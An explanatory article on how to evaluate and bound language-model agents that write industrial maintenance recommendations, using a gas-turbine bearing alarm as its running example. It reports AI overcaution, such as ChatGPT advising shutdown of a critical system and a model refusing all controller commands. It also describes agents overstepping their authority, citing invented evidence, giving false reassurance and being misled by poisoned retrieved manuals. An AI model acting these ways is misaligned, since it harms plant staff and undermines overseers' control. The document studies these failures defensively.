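# Checking maintenance recommendations written by language models before use in industry

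## What a maintenance recommendation is and what must be shown before it is used

A maintenance recommendation proposes an action or sequence of actions on a machine, with the timing and reasons. Writing recommendations is part of prognostics and health management (PHM), the practice of using machine data to detect faults, estimate how they will develop and decide on maintenance. Engineers have traditionally written the recommendations, but since 2023 researchers and suppliers have tried using large language models to write some of them. The newer systems are agents, in which the model calls diagnostic tools and consults records over several steps before it answers. The survey *Industrial Agentic AI* (2026) lists fault diagnosis, maintenance scheduling, spare-parts coordination and work-order dispatch among the jobs of such agents.

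Before a plant uses an agent, its staff need to know whether the agent's advice is safe and whether it improves on what they already do. An agent can diagnose a fault correctly and still give advice that is unsafe or no better than the plant's current practice.

### One alarm, from sensor to finished job

Lukens, McCabe and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Agents as Prognostics and Health Management Copilots*, used 394 case histories that GE Vernova, a maker of power equipment, published to advertise its monitoring software. In one case, at a power plant in Latin America, the temperature of a gas turbine's journal bearing, a sleeve in which the shaft turns on a film of oil, rose from 101 to 118 °C. The software flagged the deviation, and the supplier's monitoring team put it on the weekly report to discuss with the plant. The plant's staff found the bearing misaligned and realigned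 it, and the temperature fell to 97 °C.

The case follows a workflow that Peshave, Aggour and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Vector Representations of Short Text Data for Automating Recommendations*, set out for the same monitoring service:

1. Sensors send readings to the plant's historian, a database of measurements over time.
2. The historian passes them to the monitoring software.
3. Analytical models compare the readings with the values that the machine's own history would predict, check any anomaly against the signatures of known faults, and raise an alert.
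4. An analyst in the monitoring centre reviews the alert. If it deserves action, the analyst opens a case with a title, the observations, possible causes and recommended actions.
5. The plant issues a work order to investigate and repair.
6. The plant reports whether the recommendation led to the root cause and resolved the problem.

Language models are used mainly at the fourth step, which takes the most judgement. An alert does not identify a cause. *Keeping their cool* (Khonsari and Booser, 2004) points out that an overheating journal bearing can mean trouble with lubrication, alignment, contamination or load. The temperature alone does not show how urgent the problem is either. *Expected Operating Temperatures for Babbitted Bearings*, guidance from the electricity industry research institute EPRI, gives 74 to 107 °C as a general range in normal operation for bearings lined with babbitt,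 a soft metal alloy, but adds that temperatures vary with the design and that the manufacturer is the safe authority. If the turbine's bearing was lined with babbitt, as is common, 101 °C was within the general range and 118 °C was above it, but the plant could not tell from either figure whether the turbine could keep running until the weekend.

According to Lukens and Ali (2023) in *Evaluating the Performance of ChatGPT in the Automation of Maintenance Recommendations*, this loose connection between alerts and causes is why software cannot simply turn each alert into a repair job. Someone has to troubleshoot first. The advice must also take production into account. Peshave and colleagues describe a balance between running a partly degraded machine and stopping it unexpectedly for repair. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of language models on giving this advice, distinguishes the task from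 fault detection with the question "once a rule has fired, what should the technician do?"

### What the analyst or agent has to go on

How long the plant can wait depends on the bearing's remaining useful life (RUL), the estimated time or number of cycles before a part can no longer do its job. ISO's *Condition monitoring and diagnostics of machine systems* (2025), the current international standard on machine prognostics, covers this estimate. A specialist model, a conventional program built for that one task, usually produces it, and an agent may read the output. An RUL of three weeks would leave time for a planned stop, but three hours would not. Peshave and colleagues say an alert's value depends on how early in a failure it arrives and whether the crew can finish the chosen work in the time left.

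To identify possible causes, engineers use a failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), a structured list of the ways a component can fail, with causes and consequences. Plants rely on it to connect a particular failure with an abnormal sensor reading, according to *Retrieval-based and Fine-tuned LLM Approaches for Industrial Asset Health Monitoring* (2026). *AssetOpsBench* (Patel, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gathered FMEA records for a test of industrial agents. The records list the component, the mechanism of decay (wear or erosion, for instance) and the stresses that drive it, such as shock loading. An entry for the turbine might link misalignment with a hot bearing, but it could not establish that this bearing was misaligned.

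A machine's maintenance history is recorded in its work orders, which authorise jobs and later state what the crew found and did. Zhou and Patel (2026), in *An LLM-Agentic Framework for Intelligent Work Order Management in Industrial Maintenance*, list the usual contents of a work order: a description of the issue, the equipment, the priority, and the estimated and actual hours of labour. Their records came from industrial chillers, and the descriptions were full of jargon, sometimes incomplete, and had no failure codes. They used a language model and an ISO standard to draw up 137 codes in seven categories, then labelled the old jobs with them. This makes the history searchable, but a wrong label can then be mistaken for evidence to support later advice. Outsiders can seldom compare an alarm with what a crew found, because few such records are public. Patel and colleagues examined a catalogue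 of 135 public industrial datasets and found only one with any work-order or operational context.

### From retrieved cases to agents

Before language models, the main way to automate the analyst's advice was to look up past advice. Peshave and colleagues took 19,570 case titles from more than five years of monitoring, converted each title into a list of numbers, and searched for the past titles closest to a new one. The analyst could then reuse the actions from those cases, but such a system can offer only actions that someone has already recommended.

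In 2023, Lukens and Ali ran one of the first trials of a general language model. They gave ChatGPT the exam that the monitoring service uses to test new analysts, and it scored 67%, below the pass mark of 80%. They also asked it, in three different phrasings, about a sudden change in vibration at a turbine's compressor bearing. Each answer showed a grasp of the subject but was generic and too long for a working analyst, and only one put safety procedures first.

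Later systems supplied information that a chatbot alone lacked. *From Prediction to Prescription* describes a GPT-4 agent that used retrieved documents and software tools to turn a predicted fault in a linear actuator into maintenance advice. *Prescriptive Agents based on RAG for Automated Maintenance (PARAM)* (Harbola and Purwar, 2025) presents an agent that classifies bearing faults, searches manuals and the web, and writes immediate actions, an inspection checklist, a parts list and a timeline. A review, *Toward Autonomous LLM-Based AI Agents for Predictive Maintenance* (2025), argues that agents have near-term value in informing and supporting decisions, and that more autonomy would need stronger governance, benchmarks and safety evidence.

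IBM's Condition Insight Agent fits that description. It combines work orders, meter readings and FMEA into a summary with recommendations, and people make the decision. *Evidence-Driven Reasoning for Industrial Maintenance Using Heterogeneous Data* (O'Donncha, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports on its use across about 1,500 machines and other assets at 14 sites.

### How an agent writes a plan

*Knowledge Graphs as the Missing Data Layer for LLM-Based Industrial Asset Operations* (2026) describes the usual loop, in which the model reads the question, selects a tool, fills in the tool's inputs, fetches the data, interprets the result and writes an answer. In Patel and colleagues' system, a supervising agent can divide the work among four other agents, which handle sensor data, failure modes, forecasts and work orders. For the hot bearing, such an agent might fetch a month of temperatures,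 get a forecast from a specialist model, look up the bearing in the FMEA and search the work orders for recent jobs on the shaft.

The order of these calls matters. In *PHMForge*, Li and Feng (2026) tested agents on 99 scenarios with 39 diagnostic and prognostic tools and found the models better at calling tools than at planning when to call them. On the turbine, an agent with that weakness could run the forecasting tool correctly on readings from a faulty thermometer. Sometimes the right result is no forecast. In one task from Patel and colleagues, the agent is asked to forecast a chiller's energy use, but the recorded power is zero for days because the chiller was not running. The expected answer is that the data are insufficient.

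Documents reach the model through retrieval. Software cuts manuals or past cases into passages and converts each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It converts the alarm text in the same way and ranks the passages by cosine similarity:

similarity(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Here u is the vector for the alarm and v is the vector for a passage. A value near 1 means that the two vectors point in almost the same direction. The closest passages go into the language model's instructions along with the question. A passage with similar wording may still describe a different fault or a different model of machine.

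Lukens and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write two ten-step plans for finding the turbine's fault quickly, with the less invasive steps early. Without past cases, the plan put the lubrication check at step two and the bearing's alignment at step five. With up to ten similar cases in the instructions, alignment moved up to step two and the oil system down to step six. The second plan also ended with insulation around an "inner barrel tunnel" and the alignment of the fuel nozzles, details that probably came from the histories of other turbines. The researchers judged a plan by how soon a step would expose the true cause, and by that measure retrieval improved it. However, inspecting the alignment ordinarily means stopping the turbine, while a crew can usually check the oil as it runs. Neither plan includes a shutdown temperature, a step to isolate the machine, or a check after the repair, though the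 instructions had not asked for these.

A usable recommendation has to cover more than the search for a cause. For this alarm, a short good plan might read:

- **Now, with the turbine running:** compare the reading with a second sensor and the neighbouring bearings. Check oil pressure, oil temperature and vibration.
- **Until the cause is known:** follow the temperature trend. Reduce load or shut down at the limits in the manufacturer's manual.
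- **If the sensor and oil are sound:** schedule a stop within the time those limits allow, isolate the turbine and check the bearing's alignment. Misalignment is suspected and still unconfirmed.
- **After the repair:** compare the temperature with the expected value at the same load, and record the finding in the work order.

A short bad plan for the same alarm might read:

- The bearing is misaligned. Realign it at the next planned outage.
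- Continue at full load until then. The temperature is not critical.
- Inspect the fuel nozzles and insulation as a precaution.
- Close the work order once the alignment is complete.

The bad plan names the true cause, but a plant that followed it could run a bearing at 118 °C for months with no agreed point at which to stop. Its staff would work on parts unrelated to the alarm. They would also skip the check that confirmed the real repair, in which the monitoring team saw the temperature return to the value the model predicted.

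### Safety and effectiveness

A recommendation is safe if neither following it nor being reassured by it causes unacceptable harm. Bad advice can lead a technician to open a machine that nobody has isolated. False reassurance can cause harm without anyone following a wrong instruction. For example, the Condition Insight Agent sorts assets into "Normal", "Needs Attention" and "Not Enough Data", which narrows the set that people review. If it puts a failing pump in "Normal", nobody visits the pump.

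Effectiveness means that the advice leads to fewer failures, shorter stoppages or less needless work than the plant's existing analysts, software and routines do. The published turbine case puts the avoided cost at about $129,600, but this is the supplier's own estimate, which applies average North American production losses to a plant in Latin America. No one knows what would have happened to the bearing without the alert. O'Donncha and colleagues report that their agent takes 15 to 30 seconds to prepare a review that takes a person 20 to 30 minutes. The manual time comes from conversations with practitioners, and people still have to validate the output. The saving in analysts' time still looks large, but it does not show whether the machines break down less often.

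Advice can pass one test and fail the other. Lukens and Ali found that ChatGPT was generally too cautious and would recommend turning off a critical system because a bearing had warmed up. Stopping the turbine at every such alarm would protect the bearing but would probably cost the plant more than its present routine. A system that shortened repairs on average would still be unacceptable if it sent someone into danger once in a thousand jobs.

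A correct diagnosis is not enough to meet either requirement, because it does not determine the action. Two of the sample cases from Harbola and Purwar have the same diagnosis, a fault in a bearing's outer race. The advice is immediate shutdown and replacement for the case the model rated as highly severe, and weekly monitoring with a replacement in preparation for the one it rated as medium. Swapping the two recommendations would leave both diagnoses correct but could wreck a machine. A correct diagnosis also doesn't show effectiveness, because the plant's staff may reach the same one unaided, as they did with the turbine.

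Success on known faults also does not show how an agent would handle most of the daily work. Lukens and colleagues caution that their cases are cleaned-up success stories, whereas in service nearly all observations come from healthy machines and most alerts are false. An agent that finds the cause in every published case might still repeatedly send crews to inspect healthy machines.

### What an assurance has to specify

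Evidence on either claim applies only to the system that was tested. The language model is the part most likely to change without any action by the plant. Lukens and Ali tested theirs in the spring of 2023, and updates had already altered some of the answers by the time they revised their paper that August. Tools matter at least as much. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026), summarizing Li and Feng's results, reports that the best agent completed 80.8% of the tasks with its specialist tools and 25% without them. Pass rates also differed by class of machine, at 84.1% for bearings and 42.7% for motors. Good results on the turbine's bearing would therefore be weak grounds for trusting the same agent with a feed pump's motor.

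The right recommendation also depends on the site. Practitioners who overruled the Condition Insight Agent did so mainly because of local knowledge or upcoming operational changes. A turbine due for removal next month needs different maintenance advice from an identical one that must run all winter, and the records an agent can search may not include those plans.

A useful assurance is therefore narrow. For the running example, it would specify the model version, the tools and document collection, the equipment (journal bearings on one type of gas turbine), the plant, and how much authority the agent has. If the supplier replaces the model or the plant adds a new class of machine, the old evidence no longer covers the system in use, and someone has to decide which tests to repeat.

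## Setting the limits of use: authority, hazards and legal duties

Plant managers have to decide what an agent may influence before anyone tests it, because that decision determines which of its mistakes could hurt someone and which would only waste an engineer's time.

An agent can do harm even without access to the controls, for example by giving a wrong "Normal" label. A plant should therefore list everything the agent's output can affect: the order of the review queue, the text of work orders, spare-parts orders, maintenance dates, machine settings and any protective system.

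### Three levels of authority

*ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026), a framework for judging actions that language models propose in process plants, distinguishes three levels of authority. The turbine examples below are not from the paper.

- **A0, advisory:** the model may explain, set priorities, recommend checks and suggest that someone more senior take over. It may not issue an instruction to manipulate the plant. For the hot bearing, it could suggest comparing a second thermometer and calling the turbine engineer.
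- **A1, supervised:** the model may also propose bounded corrective actions, which a person approves, once the preconditions in the procedure hold. It could propose a 10% cut in load, or a work order to realign the bearing.
- **A2, constrained autonomous:** the model may propose actions from a predefined set, inside a fixed operating envelope. The name implies that some of these go ahead without separate approval. Software might then cut the load by up to 10% by itself, but could never restart the turbine.

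*Demonstration and Evaluation of Explainable and Trustworthy Predictive Technology for Condition-based Maintenance* (Walker, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool for nuclear plants' circulating water systems that fits A0 fairly well. Specialist models make the diagnosis, and language models answer questions about it, its confidence and the related work orders. Many products that suppliers call advisory go further. The A0 list doesn't include corrective actions, so an agent that writes "realign the bearing" arguably needs A1. The plant should assign the level based on what the agent's messages can contain, regardless of the supplier's label.

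In the framework, an agent's authority may narrow during an incident if the evidence gets worse, the plant is running abnormally or site policy requires it. For example, if one of the turbine's two thermometers fails, an A1 agent might drop to A0 until a technician replaces the thermometer. The model cannot expand its own authority by stating that it needs to do more.

The rule allows the agent's authority to be narrowed but not expanded, because the request for more authority comes from the component the limit is meant to contain. If the model's assessment of the situation is wrong, its estimate of the authority it needs will probably be wrong too, and a misleading passage in a retrieved manual could prompt the request. The plant's hazard analysis also covers only the authority originally granted. It still applies if that authority is narrowed, but expansion would take the agent outside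 the analysis when people have the least time to think.

An agent at any level of authority can still raise the alarm if it spots an emergency that nobody else has noticed. If the response has to be faster than a person can manage, the plant needs an engineered protective system, such as the automatic trip that shuts a turbine down at a set limit. The rule will occasionally prevent a good action, but that seems acceptable.

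In one of the framework's test cases, on a distillation column, the right answer is to escalate because the model lacks the authority to act. Misra and colleagues have so far released only two plant profiles, for that column and a chemical reactor, both from their own project. Their levels are useful vocabulary, but nobody has yet shown that they suit work on rotating machines. The plant must also enforce the level through access rights, because an instruction telling the model not to change the load is weak protection if its account on the control system allows it to.

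### A hazard analysis of the advice

Process engineers look for hazards with a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which a team goes through a design and asks what would happen if a flow were absent, too high, reversed and so on. The same method works on maintenance recommendations. For each kind of recommendation, the team asks what happens if it is wrong, late or missing, or if people trust it too much. The team needs an operator, a maintenance engineer and a safety engineer who know the machine, plus someone who knows how the agent fails.

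The table uses the turbine whose bearing rose to 118 °C as an example, on the assumption that the turbine has a temperature trip that works without the agent. "Keep running" means the agent accepts that something is abnormal but supports continued operation for a stated time. "Do nothing" means the agent treats the alert as false.

| Recommendation | Wrong | Late | Missing | Wrongly trusted | Evidence needed |
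|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Lost output, needless restart | Damage has begun | Turbine runs on until it trips | Crew takes "stopped" to mean "isolated" | Moderate |
| Keep running | Bearing fails, with possible shaft damage or oil fire | Plant stops a turbine that could have run | Same needless stop | Staff stop watching the trend | Very strong |
| Inspect | Wasted visit, or damage from opening a sound bearing | Fault grows before anyone looks | Cause stays unknown | A clean oil check passes for a sound bearing | Light for outside checks, strong for opening |
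| Repair | Crew disturbs a sound part and leaves the fault | Planned stop passes without the job | Known fault persists | Crew skips the check afterwards | Strong |
| Change a setting | New setting adds stress or hides the fault | Setting no longer suits the machine's state | Bearing gets no relief | Temporary setting becomes permanent | Strong, and very strong for alarm limits |
| Do nothing | Fault grows with nobody watching | Analysts chase a false alarm | Same wasted time | Staff discount the next alert too | Strong |

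The last column depends on how severe the worst credible outcome is and whether anything independent of the agent would prevent it. Advice to look at the machine from outside needs little support. A wrong suggestion to check the oil pressure wastes ten minutes, and the technician sees the result at once. If the agent advises opening the bearing, the crew is exposed to stored energy and may damage a healthy part, so the agent should first have ruled out a bad sensor and an oil problem.

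A recommendation to keep running needs the most evidence, because it extends the time that people and equipment are exposed to risk. The agent should give positive evidence for it: two agreeing instruments, a temperature below the manufacturer's limit, a steady trend, and a remaining-life forecast that comfortably exceeds the time requested. The recommendation should also expire, as in "Run until Friday at 80% load unless the temperature passes 120 °C", so that the shift knows when to act. The temperature limit in that example would have to come from the manual.

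Stopping this turbine is usually the safe choice, so moderate evidence is enough to justify stopping it when the temperature is high and rising. But a sudden stop can create a hazard if the turbine powers a process that needs continuous cooling. The team has to check whether stopping is safe for each machine.

A wrong "do nothing" may look milder than a wrong "keep running", but it will probably come up far more often, since most alerts in service are false. A rough estimate shows how volume and safeguards combine:

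expected harmful failures per year = N × p × m × t

Here N is the number of times a year that the agent recommends carrying on, p is the share of those recommendations that are dangerously wrong, m is the share of the wrong ones that people miss, and t is the probability that the trip fails to act. If, for illustration, N is 100, p is 2%, m is one half and t is 1%, the result is 0.01 harmful failures a year, or one a century. If the fault can cause harm without reaching the trip temperature, t becomes 1 and the plant should expect one such failure every year.

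Engineers make more careful estimates of this kind in a layer of protection analysis (LOPA), which gives credit only to safeguards that do not depend on each other. The formula also assumes that the safeguards are independent. If a single faulty thermometer fed the agent, the operator's screen and the trip, that assumption would be false, and the true risk would be far higher than the formula gives.

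Two limits for the turbine follow. First, the agent may never recommend bypassing the trip, raising its set point or postponing its test, because the estimate for every other recommendation relies on the trip. Anyone who wants one of those changes has to start the request without the agent. Second, staff have to notice when the agent stops working. An agent that has lost its data connection shows the same empty screen as one with nothing to report, so it should send a regular status message, and staff need a routine for days when none arrives.

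### What European law requires in December 2026

The turbine in the running example is in Latin America. If it ran in the European Union, two product laws would matter most. The Machinery Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, governs the safety of machines placed on the market. It applies from 20 January 2027 with no transition period, according to *EU Machinery Regulation 2027* (2026), a guide for importers by the sourcing firm Hansato. Until then, the 2006 Machinery Directive applies.

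Parts of the European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, already apply, but its requirements for high-risk systems do not yet. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act and moved the start dates for these requirements to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas of use, such as critical infrastructure, and 2 August 2028 for systems connected with regulated products.

Maintenance advice can become high-risk by either route, and both depend on whether the agent is a "safety component". The amended definition covers a component that fulfils a safety function, meaning that its supplier intends it to prevent or reduce danger to people or property. It also covers any component whose failure or malfunction endangers them. Under the preamble, systems meant solely for user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency or automation have no safety function. However,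 an agent meant only for these purposes can still be a safety component if its failure or malfunction endangers people or property.

**The product route.** The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) apply the definition to maintenance. The Commission published the draft in May, before the amendment, but the amended text keeps both parts of the definition. Under the draft, detecting a need for maintenance can be a safety function if neglecting the work may harm people or property. The draft gives the example of a system that detects worn safety-related parts. Evidence of purpose includes the supplier's instructions and sales materials, such as a brochure that promises fewer injuries. The failure test covers false negatives and cases where a product remains in an unsafe state. Damage to property counts, but purely financial loss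 does not. Selling the agent as a remote service or an add-on makes no difference.

On these tests, an agent that might wrongly clear a dangerously hot bearing could be a safety component. It is high-risk only if the law on the product also requires a third-party conformity assessment. The manufacturer cannot avoid this classification by choosing a self-assessment option based on harmonised standards.

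For machinery, this condition depends on a list in Annex I of the Machinery Regulation. The list includes certain presses and saws but not gas turbines. It also includes safety components with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour that use machine learning to ensure safety functions, so an agent sold to protect people from a bursting turbine might qualify in its own right. It is unclear from this wording whether a language model counts as self-evolving if its weights stay fixed after training. An agent that helps an engineer plan bearing work on the turbine will most likely fall outside the list.

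Even if the system were covered, its supplier would not yet face detailed AI requirements. The July amendment moved machinery to a part of the AI Act under which most of the Act's rules do not apply to it directly. The Commission must instead add requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. These must reflect the Act's rules on matters such as risk management, human oversight, accuracy, logs and the reporting of serious incidents.

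Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, call the interval a two-year limbo and object that technical standards cannot create protections that legislation does not guarantee. EUROGIP, a French body that works on occupational risks, says that lawmakers meant to reorganise the duties and that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes. Ståhl and Romani's criticism of the uncertainty is fair, but no existing protection lapsed, because the high-risk rules had not begun to apply to machinery, and the general safety requirements for machines continue. Suppliers who want to prepare have little to work from, because the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists one published harmonised standard for high-risk AI, on quality management, with the rest still in development.

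The AI Act's list of sensitive uses also matters for power plants, because it includes safety components in the management and operation of electricity supply. In the European Commission's draft examples, a predictive-maintenance system that is one precaution among other safeguards is not a safety component, since the infrastructure can operate safely without it. The same reasoning applies to software that warns a grid control centre of an impending outage and leaves the response to the operator.

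That exemption depends on the plant keeping its other safeguards. If managers cancel routine bearing inspections because the agent seems to cover them, the agent is no longer one precaution among several, and the argument for exempting it weakens. The plant should record which safeguards the classification assumes and review the classification whenever one is no longer in place.

If a high-risk agent is already on the market when the rules begin to apply, they cover it only once its design changes significantly. Replacing its language model could well count as such a change, so suppliers should not rely on the exemption lasting.

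Some duties already apply to agents that are not high-risk, including two that do not concern whether the advice is correct. Suppliers and plants must take measures to support the AI literacy of staff who use the system, but need not guarantee any particular level. Suppliers of systems that generate text must also mark the output as artificial in a form that machines can detect. The deadline for systems on the market before August 2026 was 2 December.

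Other duties arise when an agent connects to a machine or proposes changes to it. The Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to design machines so that connecting a remote device does not create a hazardous situation. A plant can take on the manufacturer's duties if it changes a machine in a way the manufacturer did not foresee and the change creates a hazard that needs new protective measures. This applies to digital changes as well as physical ones, so a recommendation to change a controller setting could have legal consequences that a recommendation to change the oil would not.

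Aviation is stricter about who may act on advice. EU rules for approved aircraft maintenance organisations require mechanics to work from approved data and authorised staff to sign the aircraft back into service. The European Union's July amendment leaves that system in place. It requires the Commission to take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account whenever it writes aviation rules on AI safety components, but sets no deadline. Machinery law has no general equivalent of this sign-off, but a factory can create one by naming the person who may accept each kind of recommendation.

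### Safety functions, changes and isolation

Older rules on industrial safety mostly predate language models and do not mention them. They restrict what an agent may recommend all the same.

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for functional safety, covering electrical, electronic and programmable systems that carry out safety functions. IEC 61511 applies its approach to the process industries, including non-nuclear power generation. Under both, engineers identify the hazards, assign safety functions to control them, and give each function a safety integrity level (SIL). A SIL 2 function that acts only on demand must fail, on average, in fewer than 1 in 100 demands, and a SIL 3 function in fewer than 1 in 1,000. The owner has to test the function periodically and control every modification to it.

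No accepted method shows that a language model meets such a figure. The software part of IEC 61508 (2010 edition) advises against using artificial intelligence for fault correction at SIL 2 and above. The plant should therefore not credit the agent as a safeguard in its LOPA.

The standards place few requirements on advisory software that has no safety function and cannot interfere with one. They include no test of the quality of its maintenance advice. Following that advice can still affect a safety function indirectly, for example by delaying a trip test until next quarter to avoid an outage. The plant should send any recommendation about protective equipment to the engineer responsible for that equipment. Misra and colleagues state that results from their framework do not replace HAZOP, LOPA, SIL verification or management of change.

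**Management of change.** In the United States, the workplace safety regulator OSHA requires written change procedures for processes that hold large quantities of highly hazardous chemicals. Before changing the technology, equipment or procedures, the employer must address the change's technical basis, effect on safety, duration and authorisation, and inform and train the people affected. Replacing a part with one that meets the same specification is exempt. The EU's Seveso III Directive requires comparable procedures at major-hazard sites. Such rules would probably cover a refinery's compressor but might not cover a stand-alone turbine.

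Some of an agent's recommendations, such as a different grade of oil or a new alarm limit, are themselves changes and should go through the plant's change procedure before anyone acts on them. It is also sensible to treat a new model, tool or document collection for the agent as a change, because it can alter the advice about every machine at once. The rules do not specify whether a supplier's overnight model update counts as a change to the plant's technology, and there is room to argue that it does not if the tool only gives advice.

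OSHA's lockout rule covers maintenance in which a machine might start unexpectedly or release stored energy, and a similar rule covers power plants. Before work begins, the crew shuts the machine down, isolates each energy source, applies locks or tags, releases stored energy and verifies the isolation. The EU's directive on work equipment requires equipment to have clearly identifiable means of isolating it from all its energy sources.

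For the bearing job, those sources include fuel, electricity, pressurised oil and heat. They may also include the turning gear, a motor that slowly rotates the shaft after shutdown so that it cools without bending. A generic plan from a language model could easily omit the turning gear. The rules do not restrict who or what may suggest the job, but the employer remains responsible for the procedure and the crew for the physical check. The agent should therefore refer to the plant's approved isolation procedure for that turbine and never write its own. If it cannot find one, its recommendation should not include opening the machine.

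### Official guidance on AI near control systems

In December 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA, its Australian counterpart and agencies from several other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology is the hardware and software that monitors and controls physical equipment. The agencies advise owners to understand the risks of AI, check that the intended use justifies those risks, assign responsibility for the system, and keep human oversight and a way to operate safely if the AI fails. They warn strongly against letting language models make safety decisions.

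The guidance is voluntary and sets no minimum standard for maintenance advice, so a plant could follow all of it and still receive poor recommendations. Its most useful suggestion for an advisory agent is to send data out of the control system to the AI, with no standing connection back in. The turbine's agent would then read a copy of the historian on a separate network. If a corrupted manual led the agent to recommend a lower oil pressure, a person would still have to make the change.

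## How recommendations go wrong and which tests reveal it

A hazard analysis identifies the mistakes that would matter most at a particular plant. Testers then have to measure how often the agent makes them. A single average score is little help, because different mistakes need different test cases.

The table sorts bad recommendations into eight failures. One recommendation can contain several of them.

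| Failure | Example | Test that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong diagnosis | The agent blames the oil when misalignment is heating the bearing | Past cases with a confirmed cause |
| Right diagnosis, wrong action | It finds the misalignment and advises more oil flow | The same fault in two operating states that call for different actions |
| Bad timing | It waits for next month's outage when the bearing has days left | The same fault with different remaining lives and outage dates |
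| Omitted safety step | Its plan opens the bearing without isolating the turning gear | A check for every required step and its place in the order |
| Needless invasive work | A crew opens a sound pump and lets dirt into the seal | Healthy machines and false alerts |
| Stale or missing evidence | It relies on an isolation procedure that predates a new motor | Cases with one decisive record removed or out of date |
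| Invented support | It cites a vibration trend for a pump that has no vibration sensor | A search for the record behind each cited fact |
| False reassurance | It labels a failing pump "Normal" | Early faults mixed in among healthy machines |

### Wrong action or timing after a correct diagnosis

According to Misra and colleagues, the action that follows a correct diagnosis can still conflict with a procedure, exceed the agent's authority, rest on invalid evidence or cause physical harm. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal study of how to halt AI agents, compares halting them with shutting down process plants, which stop in a set order because cutting power or closing a valve without regard to the pressure, temperature or state of a reaction can cause the release that the operator wanted to prevent. An agent that correctly finds that a reactor's cooling pump is failing could create this danger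 by advising the operator to switch the pump off at once.

An assessor can test the choice of action by keeping the fault the same and changing the state of the machine. *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model* (2026) did something similar with commands to industrial controllers. Its test has 15 pairs of cases. Both cases in a pair have the same command but different machine states, and the command is safe in only one of them. When four language models were shown the command without the state, none could reliably tell the two cases apart, even when given the safety rules. One model allowed every command and another refused them all.

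Either habit gets exactly half of the answers right, so the assessor should give credit only when a model gets both halves of a pair right. Fifteen pairs are too few to rank models but enough to show that some errors come from missing data, which a better model could not make up for. For example, an agent cannot determine whether "check the alignment" is safe advice if it has no data on whether the turbine is running.

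Timing needs its own test cases. *IndustryAssetEQA* (2026), a system that answers questions about machine maintenance, includes the question of whether to open a work order now or keep monitoring. In one example, a risk model puts the probability of failure close to 1, and the expected answer is to open the work order. This tests urgency but not the date of the repair, which matters because a crew could open a work order today and schedule the repair too late to prevent the breakdown.

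A fuller test would give the agent the same bearing fault in three cases, with a remaining life of three hours, three days and three weeks, and a planned outage in ten days. The right advice is to stop now in the first case, arrange a special stop in the second, and wait for the outage with closer monitoring in the third. An agent that answers "next outage" in all three cases is ignoring the remaining-life forecast.

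### Safety steps that go missing

No published study appears to report how often language models leave isolation steps out of plant maintenance plans. The closest recent measurement comes from consumer repairs. In *Evaluating LLMs' Effectiveness on Real-World Consumer Device Repair Questions*, Rahman, Hasan and colleagues (2026) asked six models 991 questions from Reddit about phones, computers and lost data. Another model, GPT-5.4 mini, then scored each answer as safe or unsafe.

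GPT-5.4 had the highest safety scores, including 0.88 out of 1 for computer repair in English. On phone repair, Claude 4.6, Gemini 3.1 and Qwen 3.6 all scored below 0.25. Claude's unsafe answers typically had weak warnings about batteries, liquid damage or invasive procedures. More complete or more practical answers were not reliably safer, so a plant cannot infer safety from a good score for completeness.

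The rates probably do not apply to industry. The instructions asked for concise answers, which may have led the models to leave out warnings, and the readers were amateurs, who needed more warnings than a trained fitter would. The judge was also a smaller model from the same family as the one that ranked first.

Two studies closer to industry found related problems. In *Is Vibe Coding the Future?* (2026), language models wrote small programs for safety calculations on building sites, and 31.56% of the programs gave no definite instruction. For example, a program might print a maximum load and leave the worker to decide whether to proceed. In *Intelligent Manufacturing Support* (2025), experts found several critical errors about safety-related machine settings in answers from GPT-4o, now an old model.

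Paperwork written by people is also imperfect. Occupational Health & Safety's *Lockout/Tagout's Evidence Gap* (2026) reports that US inspectors cited employers for 4,771 breaches of the lockout rule in fiscal year 2025, and that missing paperwork accounted for over 70% of them. A fair test should therefore use the same checklist to compare the agent's plans with the plant's current plans.

The checklist has to cover the order of steps as well as their presence. A search for the word "isolate" would pass a plan that opens the bearing before isolating the turbine. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) describes a household task in which an agent has to clean an electric fan, and one of the checks is whether it switched the power off before wiping the fan. For the turbine, the checker would look for every lockout step, in the right order, before the step that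 opens the housing. The agent should refer to the plant's approved procedure, and it passes if it cites the right one at the right point.

Comparing the agent's text with an expert's text is a poor way to check whether a recommendation is correct. *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* had four models write hazard studies. All four scored above 86% for similarity to the reference, yet only 19% to 37% of their scenarios were valid. A plan that lacks one line about the turning gear would also look very similar to a correct plan. *How2Everything* (2026) grades written procedures by looking for critical failures, such as soaking lentils for 30 minutes when they need eight hours. In a maintenance plan, a missing isolation step should count as a critical failure, however good the rest of the plan is.

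Some omissions happen only when the job changes. *Design Didn't Prevent These Hazard Exposures* (2025) describes a repair whose original scope was well planned. The crew then found that another assembly needed replacing, and nobody paused to look for the hazards of the extra work. An assessor can recreate this by asking the agent for a plan to realign the bearing, then asking it to replace a coupling as well. The agent should go back to the isolation procedure before it adds any steps.

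### Missing, stale and invented evidence

An agent can give dangerous advice even when every fact it has read is true, if the decisive fact is missing. *EpiSEM-Bench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 300 pairs of office and computing tasks. In one version of each task a rule forbids the action, and in the other the same action is allowed. The evaluators hide facts that the rule depends on, such as a payment limit, and leave the rest intact.

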